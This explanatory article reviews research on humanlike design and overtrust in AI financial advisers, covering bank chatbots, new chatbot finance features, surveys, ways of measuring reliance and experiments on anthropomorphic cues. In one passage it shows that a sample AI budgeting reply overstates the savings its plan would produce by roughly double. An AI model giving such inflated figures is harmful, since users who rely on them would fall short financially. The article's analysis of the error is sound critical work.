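# Humanlike Design and Overtrust in AI Financial and Advice Systems

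## Humanlike AI advisers and what counts as overtrust

Humanlike design, or anthropomorphic design, gives software features that make it resemble a person, such as a name, a face, a voice or a friendly manner. Banks, investment firms and AI companies build these features into software that gives advice, much of it about money. Overtrust means trusting an adviser more than its quality warrants, and people show it when they follow bad advice. Psychologists, marketing scholars and computer scientists have run experiments on the link between the two, many of which test whether people check advice less when the software seems human.

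Financial advice is a convenient subject for experiments on overtrust because the experimenter can often say in advance which advice is right. But a user who takes bad pension advice may not find out for twenty years, and by then a market crash or a lost job may have obscured the effect of the advice.

### The systems

The oldest of these systems, robo-advisers, involve little conversation. A robo-adviser is software that recommends or manages investments based on a user's answers to a questionnaire. The questions cover income, savings, goals, when the user will need the money and how they would react to a fall in the market. The software turns the answers into a risk score and uses it to select a portfolio, usually from a short menu of funds. The questionnaire doesn't need a personality, though a firm can give it a name and a face.

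Conversational advisers work through dialogue instead. Some follow a script, while others run on a large language model, a program that has learned to generate text from a vast body of writing. The best-known bank example is Bank of America's Erica, launched in 2018 under a woman's first name. By October 2026, according to Bank of America (2026), Erica was helping more than 24.2 million clients and had handled 3.8 billion interactions, at a current rate of nearly 200 million a quarter. That is about eight per client per quarter, which seems more like checking a balance than consulting an adviser. ATM Marketplace's *Bank of America's Erica surpasses 3B user interactions* (2025) lists mostly simple services, such as showing balance trends, checking eligibility for the bank's rewards programme and booking appointments with a human banker, but it also lists advice on nearly 50 investment topics.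 Nikki Katz, the bank's head of digital, describes Erica in more personal terms in FF News' *BofA's Erica Surpasses 2 Billion Interactions, Helping 42 Million Clients Since Launch*, calling it a "personal concierge" and "a true guide by their side".

People ask general chatbots about money even though nobody designed them as financial advisers. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 200 million people do so each month. On 15 May 2026, OpenAI opened a preview of a dedicated finance feature to US Pro subscribers, and by 25 June Plus subscribers had it too. Users link their accounts through Plaid, a company that connects banks to other firms' apps, and ChatGPT can then read their balances, transactions, investments and debts. It can also store what users mention about their lives, such as a loan from their parents, as "financial memories" for later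 conversations.

Anthropic followed on 5 November with a beta version of Claude Personal Finance. *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (Keverenge, 2026) compares it with ChatGPT's feature and with Google's Gemini, which can analyse spending through Google Wallet. Claude has access to less financial data than ChatGPT. *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that it can read up to 24 months of transactions from as many as 16 banks, but only the balance of an investment account, not the holdings or trades. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT is "not a replacement for professional financial advice", and Anthropic says that its feature is not intended to provide investment advice and that users should verify important figures. Despite these disclaimers, a reply that proposes a monthly cap on restaurant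 spending is advice in the ordinary sense.

Neither finance feature can move money. The user has to carry out the chatbot's recommendations, which leaves time to reconsider. In shopping, that delay is already shrinking. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) announces a payment tool that lets software agents complete purchases once the user approves, which makes the approval one of the few points at which a person can still catch a mistake.

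ChatGPT has no human first name or face, but its finance feature can still sound human. OpenAI's launch page shows two sample replies to a user who wants to save a little more. The first, written without access to the user's accounts, is a list of general tips. The second, written with access, opens its proposal with "Here's the plan I'd use for the next few months" and advises against trying to cut "every small pleasure". It reads like a note from a considerate planner who has carefully studied the client's statements.

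The plan also overstates how much the user would save. The user in the sample spent about $1,620 on dining in the 98 days from 1 February to 9 May, or roughly $500 a month. The plan's dining cap of $450 a month would therefore save about $50, but the plan counts $200. Shopping ran at about $390 a month, so the $300 cap would save about $90, but the plan again counts $200. Across all five spending categories, the caps would save at most about $345 a month, while the plan claims roughly $705. It recommends an automatic transfer of $500 a month into savings, so a user who set up that transfer and kept exactly to every cap would fall short by $150 or more each month. Anyone could find the error with simple arithmetic, but only if they thought to check.

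### Use and trust in 2026

The best recent US figures come from a Gallup survey of 5,075 adults aged 21 and over, conducted with the financial services firm Edward Jones between 20 March and 6 April 2026. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports that three-quarters of Americans had looked for financial guidance in the past year. Of those, 18% had used an AI tool such as ChatGPT or Claude, 32% a professional adviser and 73% their own internet research. Robo-advisers were among the less common sources, according to *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune. The story's headline is wrong, because the figure of about one in five applies only to people who sought advice. The share of all adults is closer to 13 or 14%.

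In Gallup's survey, only 3% of adults had a great deal of confidence in AI's expertise in managing money, and about three in ten had at least some. For human advisers, the shares were about a quarter and 79%. Gallup asked all adults about their confidence, and most had not used AI for this purpose, so these figures don't show that people use AI without trusting it. The users may well be the people who trust it. About a quarter of Gen Z and millennial advice-seekers had used AI, compared with 7% of baby boomers, and the younger groups also had more confidence in it, which suggests that use and trust go together.

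Financial stress is also linked to AI use, though less strongly than age is. Among advice-seekers whom Gallup classed as financially stressed, 21% had used AI and 14% a professional adviser. Among the financially fulfilled, 15% had used AI and 60% a professional. The people least able to absorb a mistake are therefore somewhat more likely to get advice from AI, and much less likely to have a professional who might correct it.

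A newer survey, which the insurer New York Life conducted with 2,278 adults in July 2026, comes closer to measuring behaviour. *AI financial advice sparks demand for human advisors among Gen Z* (Randall, 2026) reports that 82% of those who had sought financial guidance from AI rated its quality as at least "good", but only 23% acted on it without first seeking other confirmation. Among those who held back, 54% ran an internet search, 31% asked a friend or relative, and 29% checked with a second AI tool. Checking with a second tool is a weaker test if the two tools tend to make the same mistakes.

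Other surveys suggest that people are less cautious. JD Power's *Financially Stressed Canadians Expect Banks to Provide Guidance but Turn to AI* (2026) found that 41% of Canadian AI users turn to it for financial advice and that 73% of those users act on the advice. This need not contradict New York Life's 23%, because a person can check advice and then act on it. American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice* reports a survey for TD Bank in which 62% of Americans trusted AI to provide honest and reliable information and 77% of Gen Z used it to make financial decisions. The 62% is about double the share of adults who told Gallup they had at least some confidence in AI's expertise with money. But the TD question covers information in general, and a person can believe what a chatbot says about mortgages without letting it choose one. Because the results depend so much on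 how the question is worded, none of these percentages can serve as a general measure of trust in AI advice.

They also don't show whether the trust is misplaced. The closest thing to a measure of harm is a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults, reported in PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (2026), in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. The survey came from Pearl.com, a professional services platform with a commercial interest in the answer. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't separate bad advice from bad luck, since a sensible index fund can also lose $100 in an afternoon.

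### From trust to overtrust

Humanlike design refers to features of the software, such as a name or portrait, that a firm can add or remove. Perceived human-likeness is how human the system seems to a given user. The same name and portrait may make the system seem human to one customer and look like a logo to another, so an experimenter who adds a face still has to ask participants whether it made the system seem more human. Social presence, a related term, is the feeling of dealing with someone rather than something.

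Cognitive trust is confidence in an adviser's competence and reliability, while affective trust is confidence based on the adviser's seeming warmth and care. People want both from human advisers. When New York Life asked people who prefer human guidance why, 57% mentioned trusting humans to understand their full situation, 37% wanted someone who genuinely knows them and 27% wanted emotional reassurance. Only 18% mentioned accountability. Software with a warm manner can make people feel known and reassured, but it cannot provide the same kind of accountability as human planners. The financial planner Bobbi Rebell told the Associated Press that no AI is a fiduciary, an adviser with a legal duty to put the client first.

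The two kinds of trust rest on different evidence. A record of accurate forecasts is a reason to believe the next one, but a kind tone is weak evidence at best, since a developer can give the same tone to a good model and a bad one. If humanlike design works mainly through affective trust, it can raise users' confidence without giving them any new information about the quality of the advice.

Reliance means acting on advice, which is different from saying one trusts it. For example, most of New York Life's respondents thought the guidance was good, but most also wanted confirmation before acting on it.

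To show overtrust, a researcher has to know how good the advice was and observe what people did with it, so experiments in which some of the advice is deliberately bad are especially important. An experiment that finds only that customers trust a robo-adviser more once it has a name and a friendly manner does not show overtrust. The customers may have trusted the software too little before, and the friendly manner may have brought their trust closer to what its record deserves. They may also have reported more trust on a questionnaire without changing their behavior.

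Whether advice is bad depends on what the adviser could have known at the time. A portfolio far too risky for the client's own answers is bad advice even if the market then rises, and people in experiments have accepted such portfolios from a conversational adviser. A cautious portfolio that loses money in a crash may have been good advice. Following one bad recommendation also doesn't show that a user trusts the adviser too much. If an adviser is usually right and its errors look just like its good advice, a sensible person will follow some of the errors. The worrying pattern is a user who could have told bad advice from good but stopped trying.

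### Measuring reliance

For advice that consists of a number, researchers commonly use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The participant makes an estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. Suppose someone guesses that she will need $400,000 to retire, the adviser recommends $600,000, and she settles on $450,000. She has moved $50,000 of the $200,000 between her guess and the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice and exceeds 1 if she overshoots it. If the advice matches her first guess, the formula divides by zero and the researcher has to drop the case.

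The measure captures how far people move toward the advice, and a high value can be wise or foolish. If two people's estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, each does best by averaging the two estimates, which is a weight of 0.5. That weight is too high for advice from a much worse judge.

Many financial choices are not numbers, and the user simply accepts a recommendation or rejects it. Here the useful quantity is discrimination, the share of good advice a user follows minus the share of bad advice the user follows:

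discrimination = P(follow given good advice) − P(follow given bad advice)

Discrimination is 1 for a user who accepts all the good advice and none of the bad, and 0 for a user who accepts everything or rejects everything. Studies therefore need to report discrimination together with the two rates used to calculate it, because the most credulous user and the most stubborn one get the same score.

It would be natural to assume that any loss of discrimination hurts the user. An invented example shows otherwise. Let each piece of good advice gain the user $100 if followed, and each piece of bad advice lose $300. Users follow a plain adviser on 60% of its good advice and 40% of its bad. They follow a humanlike version, which gives the same advice, on 80% of the good and 70% of the bad. Discrimination has halved, from 0.2 to 0.1. If q is the share of advice that is good, the expected gain per recommendation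 is

gain = q × P(follow given good) × 100 − (1 − q) × P(follow given bad) × 300

When q is 80%, the plain adviser yields 48 − 24 = 24 and the humanlike adviser yields 64 − 42 = 22. When q is 95%, the plain adviser yields 57 − 6 = 51 and the humanlike adviser yields 76 − 10.5 = 65.5. The last row of the table adds a user who accepts everything.

| Invented case | Follows good advice | Follows bad advice | Discrimination | Gain if 80% of advice is good | Gain if 95% is good |
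|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adviser | 60% | 40% | 0.2 | $24 | $51 |
| Humanlike adviser | 80% | 70% | 0.1 | $22 | $65.50 |
| User who accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | $20 | $80 |

The humanlike design makes users worse judges of the advice in both columns. In the first column this costs them a little money, but in the second it leaves them better off, because users of the plain adviser reject so much good advice. Users do equally well with either design when about 82% of the advice is good, and larger losses from bad advice would raise that break-even point. When 95% of the advice is good, a user who checks nothing does best on these numbers, because poor checking loses more by rejecting good advice than it saves by catching bad advice.

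Whether a humanlike manner harms users therefore depends partly on q, which they rarely know. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Thinking, the model behind its finance feature at launch, scored 79 out of 100 on an internal benchmark built with more than 50 finance professionals. That score does not measure q, because it is a weighted composite of graded quality and accuracy on challenging tasks. A reply can earn most of the marks and still contain a wrong figure that leads a user to empty their current account. The follow rates in the example are also assumptions. A humanlike manner might make users more likely to follow good and bad advice by the same amount, or hardly affect either, and only experiments can settle which.

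### Where users start from

People have attitudes to advice from software even before it is made humanlike. In 2015 the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described algorithm aversion, in which people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it, even when they had seen it forecast better than the human alternative. Four years later Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported algorithm appreciation, in which participants gave more weight to the same numerical advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. These results conflict less than their names suggest, since Logg's participants had not first watched the algorithm fail. Humanlike design acts on whichever attitude the user already has. A friendlier manner could persuade someone who has rejected a good algorithm after one visible error to use it again. It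 has less room to increase the trust of someone who already defers to computers, and might even reduce that trust by making the software seem less like a machine.

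## How names, pictures and ways of writing make software seem human

People often treat software as if it were a person, even though they know it isn't. Psychologists have two main explanations, which lead to different predictions about which users are most likely to do it.

### Why people respond to software as if it were human

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, communication researchers at Stanford University, tested whether people follow the same social rules with computers as with one another, and found that they often did. People rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the evaluation than when a different one did, much as diners give kinder answers when the waiter asks about the food. They did this even though they knew that a computer has no feelings to hurt.

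In *Social and Natural Interfaces* (1997), Nass and Reeves extended the claim to "all people". In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Nass and Moon attributed such behaviour to habit. People are so practised in politeness and reciprocity that a few social cues can trigger both before they consider whether a machine deserves them. Nass and Moon rejected the rival explanation of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to things that aren't human. They reported that people thought a "specialist" television set provided better content than a "generalist" one. A bank that introduces its chatbot as a financial expert is using a similar label.

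Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo made anthropomorphism itself the thing to explain. Their theory, which they set out in *On seeing human* (2007), concerns when people see human qualities in something and when they don't. It has three factors:

- **Knowledge about humans that comes to mind.** People know more about themselves and other people than about almost anything else, so they draw on that knowledge to make sense of something unfamiliar. They do so more readily when it looks or talks like a person.
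- **The need to predict.** People want to understand and control what is around them. Imagining that a puzzling object has intentions gives them a way to explain what it does.
- **The need for company.** People who lack human contact are more inclined to find it in pets, gadgets or gods.

The evidence on people's need to predict how things will behave is the most relevant to advice software. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, first asked students about their own computers. The more often a computer malfunctioned, the more its owner felt that it had a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52 among 49 students) or its own beliefs and desires (0.34 among 63 others). Unreliable computers may differ from reliable ones in other ways, so the researchers then varied predictability in an experiment. They gave 32 people descriptions of 30 gadgets, including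 an alarm clock that runs away from its owner or jumps on them when they press snooze. Some participants read that the owner could program which it did, and others that it might do either. On a 7-point scale of human mental qualities, the unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69. The difference was statistically significant, but both averages are near the bottom of the scale.

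Participants also rated the unpredictable gadgets as less attractive and less efficient. Something can thus seem both more human and less competent, which matters for any argument that people trust software more when it seems human. In a later experiment in the series, Waytz and colleagues found that anthropomorphising an object made it seem more predictable and easier to understand. In finance, this could falsely reassure a client who thinks of a robo-adviser as a cautious person. She may feel she understands its choices, although she has learnt nothing about how it turns her answers into a portfolio.

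Suppose a client has just inherited $40,000, has never bought a fund and is afraid of losing the money. On Nass and Reeves's account, she will respond socially to a software adviser because it converses with her, even though she would say it isn't human if asked. A professional trader would respond the same way. The client might be reluctant to criticise the adviser in a feedback form on the same screen, and might accept its title of "expert" without asking what justifies it.

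The three-factor theory gives reasons to expect a difference between her and the trader. She knows little about portfolio software, so she has little to draw on besides her ideas about human advisers. The adviser's behaviour matters a great deal to her, and she has little idea how to predict it. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a later framework for research on robots, reports that *On seeing human* links anthropomorphism to anxiety about uncertainty with an agent and to the importance of predicting what it will do. If she is also lonely, her need for company is another reason to expect the difference. But much of her anxiety is probably about the stock market rather than the software. Under the theory, that anxiety matters only if it makes her more eager to work out what the adviser is doing.

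The two explanations also have different implications for how much a questionnaire can measure. If people respond socially to software out of habit, a user might follow a friendly adviser's suggestions while sincerely rating it as a machine, and a researcher who relied on the rating would miss the effect. If people respond socially because of something they infer about the software, the rating should capture at least part of the effect.

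### Three kinds of cue

Designers can make a chatbot resemble a person through its name, its picture and the way it communicates. Researchers call these identity, visual and communicative cues. Communicative cues are the largest group and include a friendly tone, small talk, apologies, congratulations and the word "I", as well as blinking dots and pauses that suggest someone is typing. Designers add these pauses even though they make the software slower.

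*Texting with Humanlike Conversational Agents* (Seeger, Pfeiffer and Heinzl, 2021) groups the cues differently. It puts names and pictures together as signs of human identity and divides communication into verbal cues, such as small talk, and nonverbal ones, such as emoticons and typing delays. However the cues are grouped, experiments should vary them separately, and many earlier ones did not. As Seeger and colleagues point out, Theo Araujo's much-cited 2018 experiment gave a chatbot a human name and a human way of talking at the same time, so nobody can tell which made it seem more human.

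*Simulating the Effects of Social Presence on Trust, Privacy Concerns & Usage* (2020) asked people to imagine that their bank had developed a chatbot called either Emma or XRO23. Both were described as financial experts, but Emma's description included social and emotional cues, while XRO23's emphasised that it was easy to use, predictable and flexible. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from the name or from the rest of the description. The participants also only read about the chatbot, so the study could not test whether they would forget it was software while talking to it.

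Seeger and colleagues tested the cues separately and in combination, and found that adding more did not always make a chatbot seem more human. Nonverbal cues made it seem less human on their own, but more human when combined with verbal cues or signs of human identity. One possible reason is that people expect the parts of a conversation to match, and blinking typing dots don't match a reply that reads like a form letter. How human the chatbot seemed also depended heavily on whether people associate the task with computers or with humans, and on each person's general tendency to anthropomorphise. Investment advice involves both kinds of task. People expect a computer to calculate a portfolio, but many would rather discuss their fear of retiring poor with a person.

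Large language models have changed which of these cues take effort to add. A scripted chatbot is friendly only if someone writes friendly lines for it. By default, a language model uses "I", expresses sympathy, apologises and adapts its reply to what the user has just written. OpenAI's sample finance reply has much of this style. A firm that builds an adviser on such a model gets a humanlike style unless it instructs the model to write differently. In older experiments the machinelike version was the plain starting point, but today somebody would often have to design it.

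### An experiment with eight versions of one adviser

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) varied all three kinds of cue independently in a financial setting. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the 1,430 people who completed the study, 1,256 remained after attention checks. Over 90% were from the United States, half were women and the average age was 38.

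Each participant asked a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of eight versions of the adviser, covering every combination of two names, two pictures and two styles (a 2×2×2 design). The adviser was called "David" or had a bot code, and its picture was a photograph of a man or an image of a computer. In the human style, it was friendly, made small talk and displayed dots that suggested it was thinking. In the machine style, it wrote in a distant, procedural way. A window beside the chat suggested what to type at each step, which kept the conversations similar. At the end, the adviser recommended a specific investment.

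Participants then rated how human the adviser seemed, using four items from a standard questionnaire called Godspeed. They also rated their cognitive and affective trust in the adviser, their own financial knowledge and the risk of following its recommendation. All the ratings used 7-point scales.

| Cue | Machine version | Human version | Average human-likeness, machine version | Average human-likeness, human version | Difference |
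|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communicative | Distant, procedural style | Friendly style, small talk, thinking dots | 3.706 | 3.996 | 0.290 |
| Visual | Computer image | Human photo | 3.749 | 3.953 | 0.204 |
| Identity | Bot code | "David" | 3.852 | 3.859 | 0.007 |

Each row of the table averages over the other two cues. Writing style had the largest effect. The photo's effect was statistically borderline (p = 0.050), and the name made almost no difference. A bank that removed its chatbot's name and portrait but kept a language model's chatty style would be removing the two weaker cues. Names may still be useful to banks, because they may make an app easier to remember or affect what people do with the advice. Experiments on naming robo-advisers have tested the second possibility.

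The version with all three human cues scored 0.572 higher than the version with none, which is close to the sum of the three separate differences. It scored 0.650 higher than the version with the photo and name but a machinelike style. David's photo and name therefore had no detectable effect when the writing style was machinelike, which fits Seeger and colleagues' evidence that cues work better when they match.

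These effects are small. Ratings of human-likeness had a standard deviation of 1.64 points, more than five times the effect of writing style, and differences among the eight designs accounted for only 1.6% of the variation. People who saw the same version of David disagreed widely about how human he seemed. Because the tone, the small talk and the thinking dots always appeared together, the experiment also can't show which part of the human style mattered. And since participants followed suggested prompts, they had little chance to raise their own worries and see how the adviser responded. A current language model can respond sympathetically to whatever a user brings up, so it might seem more human than David did.

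### From human-likeness to trust

Reani and colleagues tested the cues separately, in combination and by comparing the eight designs as separate groups, and found no significant effect on cognitive or affective trust. But participants who found the adviser more human tended to trust it more. Perceived human-likeness correlated with affective trust at 0.59 and with cognitive trust at 0.39.

Reani and colleagues reconcile the two results by proposing that cues such as a photo or a friendly tone make the adviser seem more human to some people than to others, and that those who see it as more human trust it more. They therefore base the rest of their analysis on perceived human-likeness instead of the design. They reason, sensibly, that few firms will copy their exact combination of photo, name and style, but many will build something that users find about equally human.

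Even so, if the human style made the adviser seem more human, and seeming more human made people trust it more, the group that saw the human style should have ended up with more trust. In the paper's figures, the human style added 0.290 points of perceived human-likeness, and each extra point of human-likeness went with 0.401 more points of affective trust and 0.218 more of cognitive trust. If the link between human-likeness and trust were entirely causal, the style should have raised affective trust by about 0.12 points (0.290 × 0.401) and cognitive trust by about 0.06. With about 630 people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed differences that small.

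So the missing effect on trust doesn't refute the proposed chain. But the calculation suggests that even if the chain is real, switching this adviser from a machinelike to a humanlike style would barely change how much the average user trusts it.

The strong correlations could also have other causes. The researchers could randomly assign the adviser's design, but not how human it seemed to each person. Someone who liked the recommendation may then have rated the adviser highly for both trust and human-likeness. People who tend to anthropomorphise may also tend to trust. The questionnaires overlap too, since people who see warmth and care in software are already seeing something human in it. This overlap may partly explain why human-likeness correlates more strongly with affective trust than with cognitive trust.

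Some participants may have tended to choose high numbers on every scale. This would fit the finding that those who found the adviser more human also rated their own financial knowledge higher (0.26) and saw slightly more risk in its recommendation (0.10). It can't be the whole explanation, because people with more cognitive trust saw slightly less risk (−0.12).

### From trust to perceived risk

Reani and colleagues' main conclusion is that human-likeness makes users see less risk by raising their trust. They reach it through mediation analysis, a method that divides an association into a part that runs through some intermediate variable and a part that doesn't. The part that runs through cognitive trust, called the indirect effect, is the product of two slopes:

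indirect effect = (change in cognitive trust per point of human-likeness) × (change in perceived risk per point of cognitive trust)

For participants whose financial knowledge was one standard deviation below average, the first slope was about 0.25 and the second about −0.36. The estimated indirect effect was −0.093 (95% confidence interval −0.128 to −0.059). For those one standard deviation above average, human-likeness was less strongly associated with trust, and the indirect effect was −0.060 (−0.087 to −0.037). In their abstract, Reani and colleagues describe the indirect effect for knowledgeable users as positive, but their results show that it was negative and weaker than for novices.

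Both figures are small. If every link were causal, the human writing style would lower a novice's perceived risk through cognitive trust by less than 0.03 points on a 7-point scale (0.290 × 0.093).

Apart from this indirect effect, participants who found the adviser more human tended to see more risk than others with the same level of trust. This direct association was 0.042 per point for participants with low knowledge, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.161 for those with high knowledge. Adding the direct and indirect effects gives about −0.05 for the low-knowledge group and +0.10 for the high-knowledge group. Across the whole sample, participants who found the adviser more human felt very slightly less safe about its recommendation. Each point of human-likeness went with 0.084 points more perceived risk, after allowing for age, gender, education and income.

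The results for affective trust also don't support the claim in Reani and colleagues' abstract that human-likeness reduces perceived risk by increasing both kinds of trust. In their regression, people with more affective trust saw slightly more risk. In a second statistical model that estimated all the links together, affective trust had no significant link with risk. The researchers suggest that investors may see warmth as a sales technique, or feel uneasy about software that seems almost human. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test either.

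In their discussion, Reani and colleagues warn that users "may feel safer" with software that can make serious factual errors. Their limitations section is more careful and is a better guide to what the experiment found. There they acknowledge that participants gave all these ratings in one session and that the analysis cannot establish a causal order, which would require varying trust itself. The experiment also couldn't reveal overtrust, because the researchers did not compare responses to good and bad recommendations, and participants rated the risk without deciding whether to invest any money.

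The three-factor theory suggests that a novice, such as the anxious heir, should see the adviser as more human than an expert would, because the novice has less to go on. But in this sample, people who felt more knowledgeable about investing found it more human. They also reported more affective trust in it, with a correlation of 0.33. This is only a rough check, because participants rated their own knowledge and some may have been confident rather than expert. The rating also covered financial markets and investments, and a person can know a lot about these without knowing how a chatbot works.

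## Whether human manner, voice and face raise trust

The usual argument for giving software a human manner is that human cues create social presence, which leads people to give the software some of the trust they would give a person. Marketers who want more trust and critics who fear overtrust both rely on this argument. A lot of evidence supports it, but most of that evidence comes from questionnaires, and the average effects are small.

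### What the pooled studies found

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) reports two meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies into a single estimate. One covered social presence (25 results from 2,498 people) and the other trust (44 results from 4,147 people). The studies tested social robots, including some that existed only on a screen. Each study varied a cue such as the voice or the wording, and Xu and colleagues compared the most humanlike version with the most machinelike one. They report the effects as correlations. By a common convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large.

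| Cue | Effect on social presence | Number of results | Effect on trust | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.07–0.08 | 4 | 0.10–0.12 | 13 |
| Voice | 0.16 | 7 | 0.13 | 8 |
| Language | 0.12 | 5 | 0.22 | 7 |
| Movement | 0.24–0.30 | 4 | 0.20–0.31 | 8 |
| Facial expression and gaze | 0.69 | 1 | 0.17–0.28 | 6 |
| All cues, including others such as touch | 0.17–0.18 | 25 | 0.14–0.17 | 44 |

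Some studies reported only that a result was not significant. The lower end of each range counts those results as zero, and the upper end leaves them out. The 0.69 for faces is very weak evidence because it comes from a single study of 24 people.

These figures support the claim that human cues raise both social presence and trust, but they don't fit the idea that social presence explains all of the extra trust. If it did, a cue's effect on trust would equal its effect on social presence multiplied by the correlation between social presence and trust. In the bottom row, that correlation would have to be about 0.8 or higher, which is high for questionnaires about two different things. For language, it would have to be nearly 1.9, above the maximum possible correlation of 1. The two columns draw on partly different studies, and results from five or seven small experiments can easily be misleading.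 Still, wording probably also affects trust in other ways, such as by making a system sound well informed.

Blut, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision*, pooled data on 11,053 people who had dealt with service robots, chatbots or similar systems. They looked at how humanlike the systems seemed to users rather than at how they were designed. Perceived human-likeness correlated at 0.23 with social presence, 0.19 with trust, 0.35 with intending to use the system in future and 0.54 with perceived intelligence. Blut and colleagues adjusted all these figures upwards to allow for measurement error. None of the correlations shows which way the influence runs. For example, finding a robot clever may lead a customer to see it as more human, rather than the reverse.

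Blut and colleagues expected human-likeness to matter more in services that deal in information, such as banking and financial advice, because customers find the quality of these services hard to judge. But the differences the researchers report concern other kinds of service, such as cleaning and education.

A newer meta-analysis, Gupta and Chauhan's *Bridging the trust gap* (2026), covers only chatbots. It combined 40 publications and found that people who see a chatbot as more human also trust it more. The link was stronger in Eastern cultures and weaker where individualism was higher. Gupta and Chauhan treat usefulness, ease of use and service quality as a separate, cognitive route to trust, and usefulness was more strongly linked to trust in Western cultures.

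This evidence largely leaves out what people do. Xu and colleagues excluded five articles because they measured behaviour, such as how participants allocated resources. That keeps the meta-analysis consistent, but the trust figures in the table therefore describe only what people reported. *Calm beats cute*, a 2026 study of breathing companion robots, is typical of the questionnaire research. The more human a robot seemed, the higher participants rated its social presence and trustworthiness (standardised slopes of 0.587 and 0.583), while the link with competence was much weaker (0.136). As with Reani and colleagues' ratings, a general liking for the robot could explain part of these links.

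Results about robots may not fully apply to a banking app. Xu and colleagues found that cues had larger effects on trust when the robot was physically present. Movement was also among the strongest cues in their table, and an app can't gesture or move around a room.

### A chatbot made more human in six countries

A large experiment with a working chatbot gives much less support to the usual argument. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people chatted freely in their own languages with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The researchers told all participants that they were talking to an AI.

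The opening study explored what makes a chatbot seem human. In it, 1,100 people in ten countries talked to a chatbot for about four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards 68% rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike, 78% as empathetic and 75% as conscious. Asked to describe in their own words what had made it seem human or not, about 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether the chatbot understood their perspective, 23% how fast it responded and 18% whether it seemed authentic. But fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, and the same was true of morality, warmth and having a soul. People who rate a chatbot as conscious on a five-point scale may mean little more than that it was paying attention.

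The percentages are rough. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted the answers into 38 categories, and when two of the researchers sorted a sample by hand, they often disagreed, with an average agreement of 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gap between flow and perspective-taking may therefore not mean much, but inconsistent sorting is unlikely to explain the gap between 32% and 0.5%.

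The researchers then used these answers to design an experiment with 2,400 people, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. They varied two sets of features independently. The first, which they call design characteristics, was a human emoji as the chatbot's picture, a name such as Alex, an informal tone, emojis, and replies that varied in speed and length. The second, conversational sociability, was warmth, empathy, follow-up questions and adapting to the user's style. Each participant used a chatbot with both sets, a chatbot with only one, or a plain, factual chatbot with a robot emoji.

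The chatbot with both bundles of features, design characteristics and sociability, scored 0.386 points higher for human-likeness on a 5-point scale than the plain one (95% confidence interval 0.251 to 0.522). Design characteristics alone added 0.204 and sociability alone 0.181, so the combined effect was about the sum of the two. People also sent more messages to the fully humanlike version, by a quarter of a standard deviation, perhaps partly because it wrote more and so gave them more to answer.

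The researchers measured trust through behaviour, using a trust game, a standard exercise in experimental economics. Each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number of them to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the chatbot decided how much to give back. For example, a participant who sends 40 points keeps 60, and the chatbot receives 120. She finishes with 120 points if it returns half and 60 if it returns nothing.

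Participants sent almost exactly the same amount to the most humanlike chatbot as to the plain one, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. The experiment might have been too small to detect an effect, so the researchers also ran an equivalence test, which ruled out an effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly across the whole sample either.

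How strongly this result counts against the usual argument depends on how large an effect the argument predicts. On the same scale, Xu and colleagues' pooled effect of human cues on trust is roughly 0.28 to 0.35 standard deviations, and the equivalence test rules out an effect of that size for this chatbot in this game. But cues may raise trust only to the extent that they make the chatbot seem more human. The fully humanlike version raised perceived human-likeness by about 0.32 standard deviations. If trust rises with human-likeness at the rate of 0.19 that Blut and colleagues found, the expected gain in trust is only about 0.06 standard deviations (0.32 × 0.19). As with Reani and colleagues' adviser, the experiment would usually miss a difference that small, so people may still trust a chatbot slightly more when it seems more human to them. The experiment does make it unlikely that a friendlier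 manner and a name would greatly change how the average person treats a chatbot.

The game also made it hard for a warm manner to have any effect. The researchers told participants that the chatbot was trying to maximise its own points, and anyone who believed this had good reason to send nothing, however pleasant the chat about food had been. Sending points also depends mainly on whether people expect the chatbot to be generous, while someone deciding whether to follow its pension advice has to judge whether the advice is right.

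The conversations were also short, in text, and about low-stakes subjects, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues acknowledge that trust may work differently when people want financial guidance. Even the plain version ran on GPT-4o, which is fluent and sociable by default, so the experiment compared a fairly humanlike chatbot with a more humanlike one. Three of the four researchers work for Google, which sells chatbots, and the fourth did the work while at Google. They wrote their plan for the experiment in advance, but an upload problem kept them from registering it before they collected the data.

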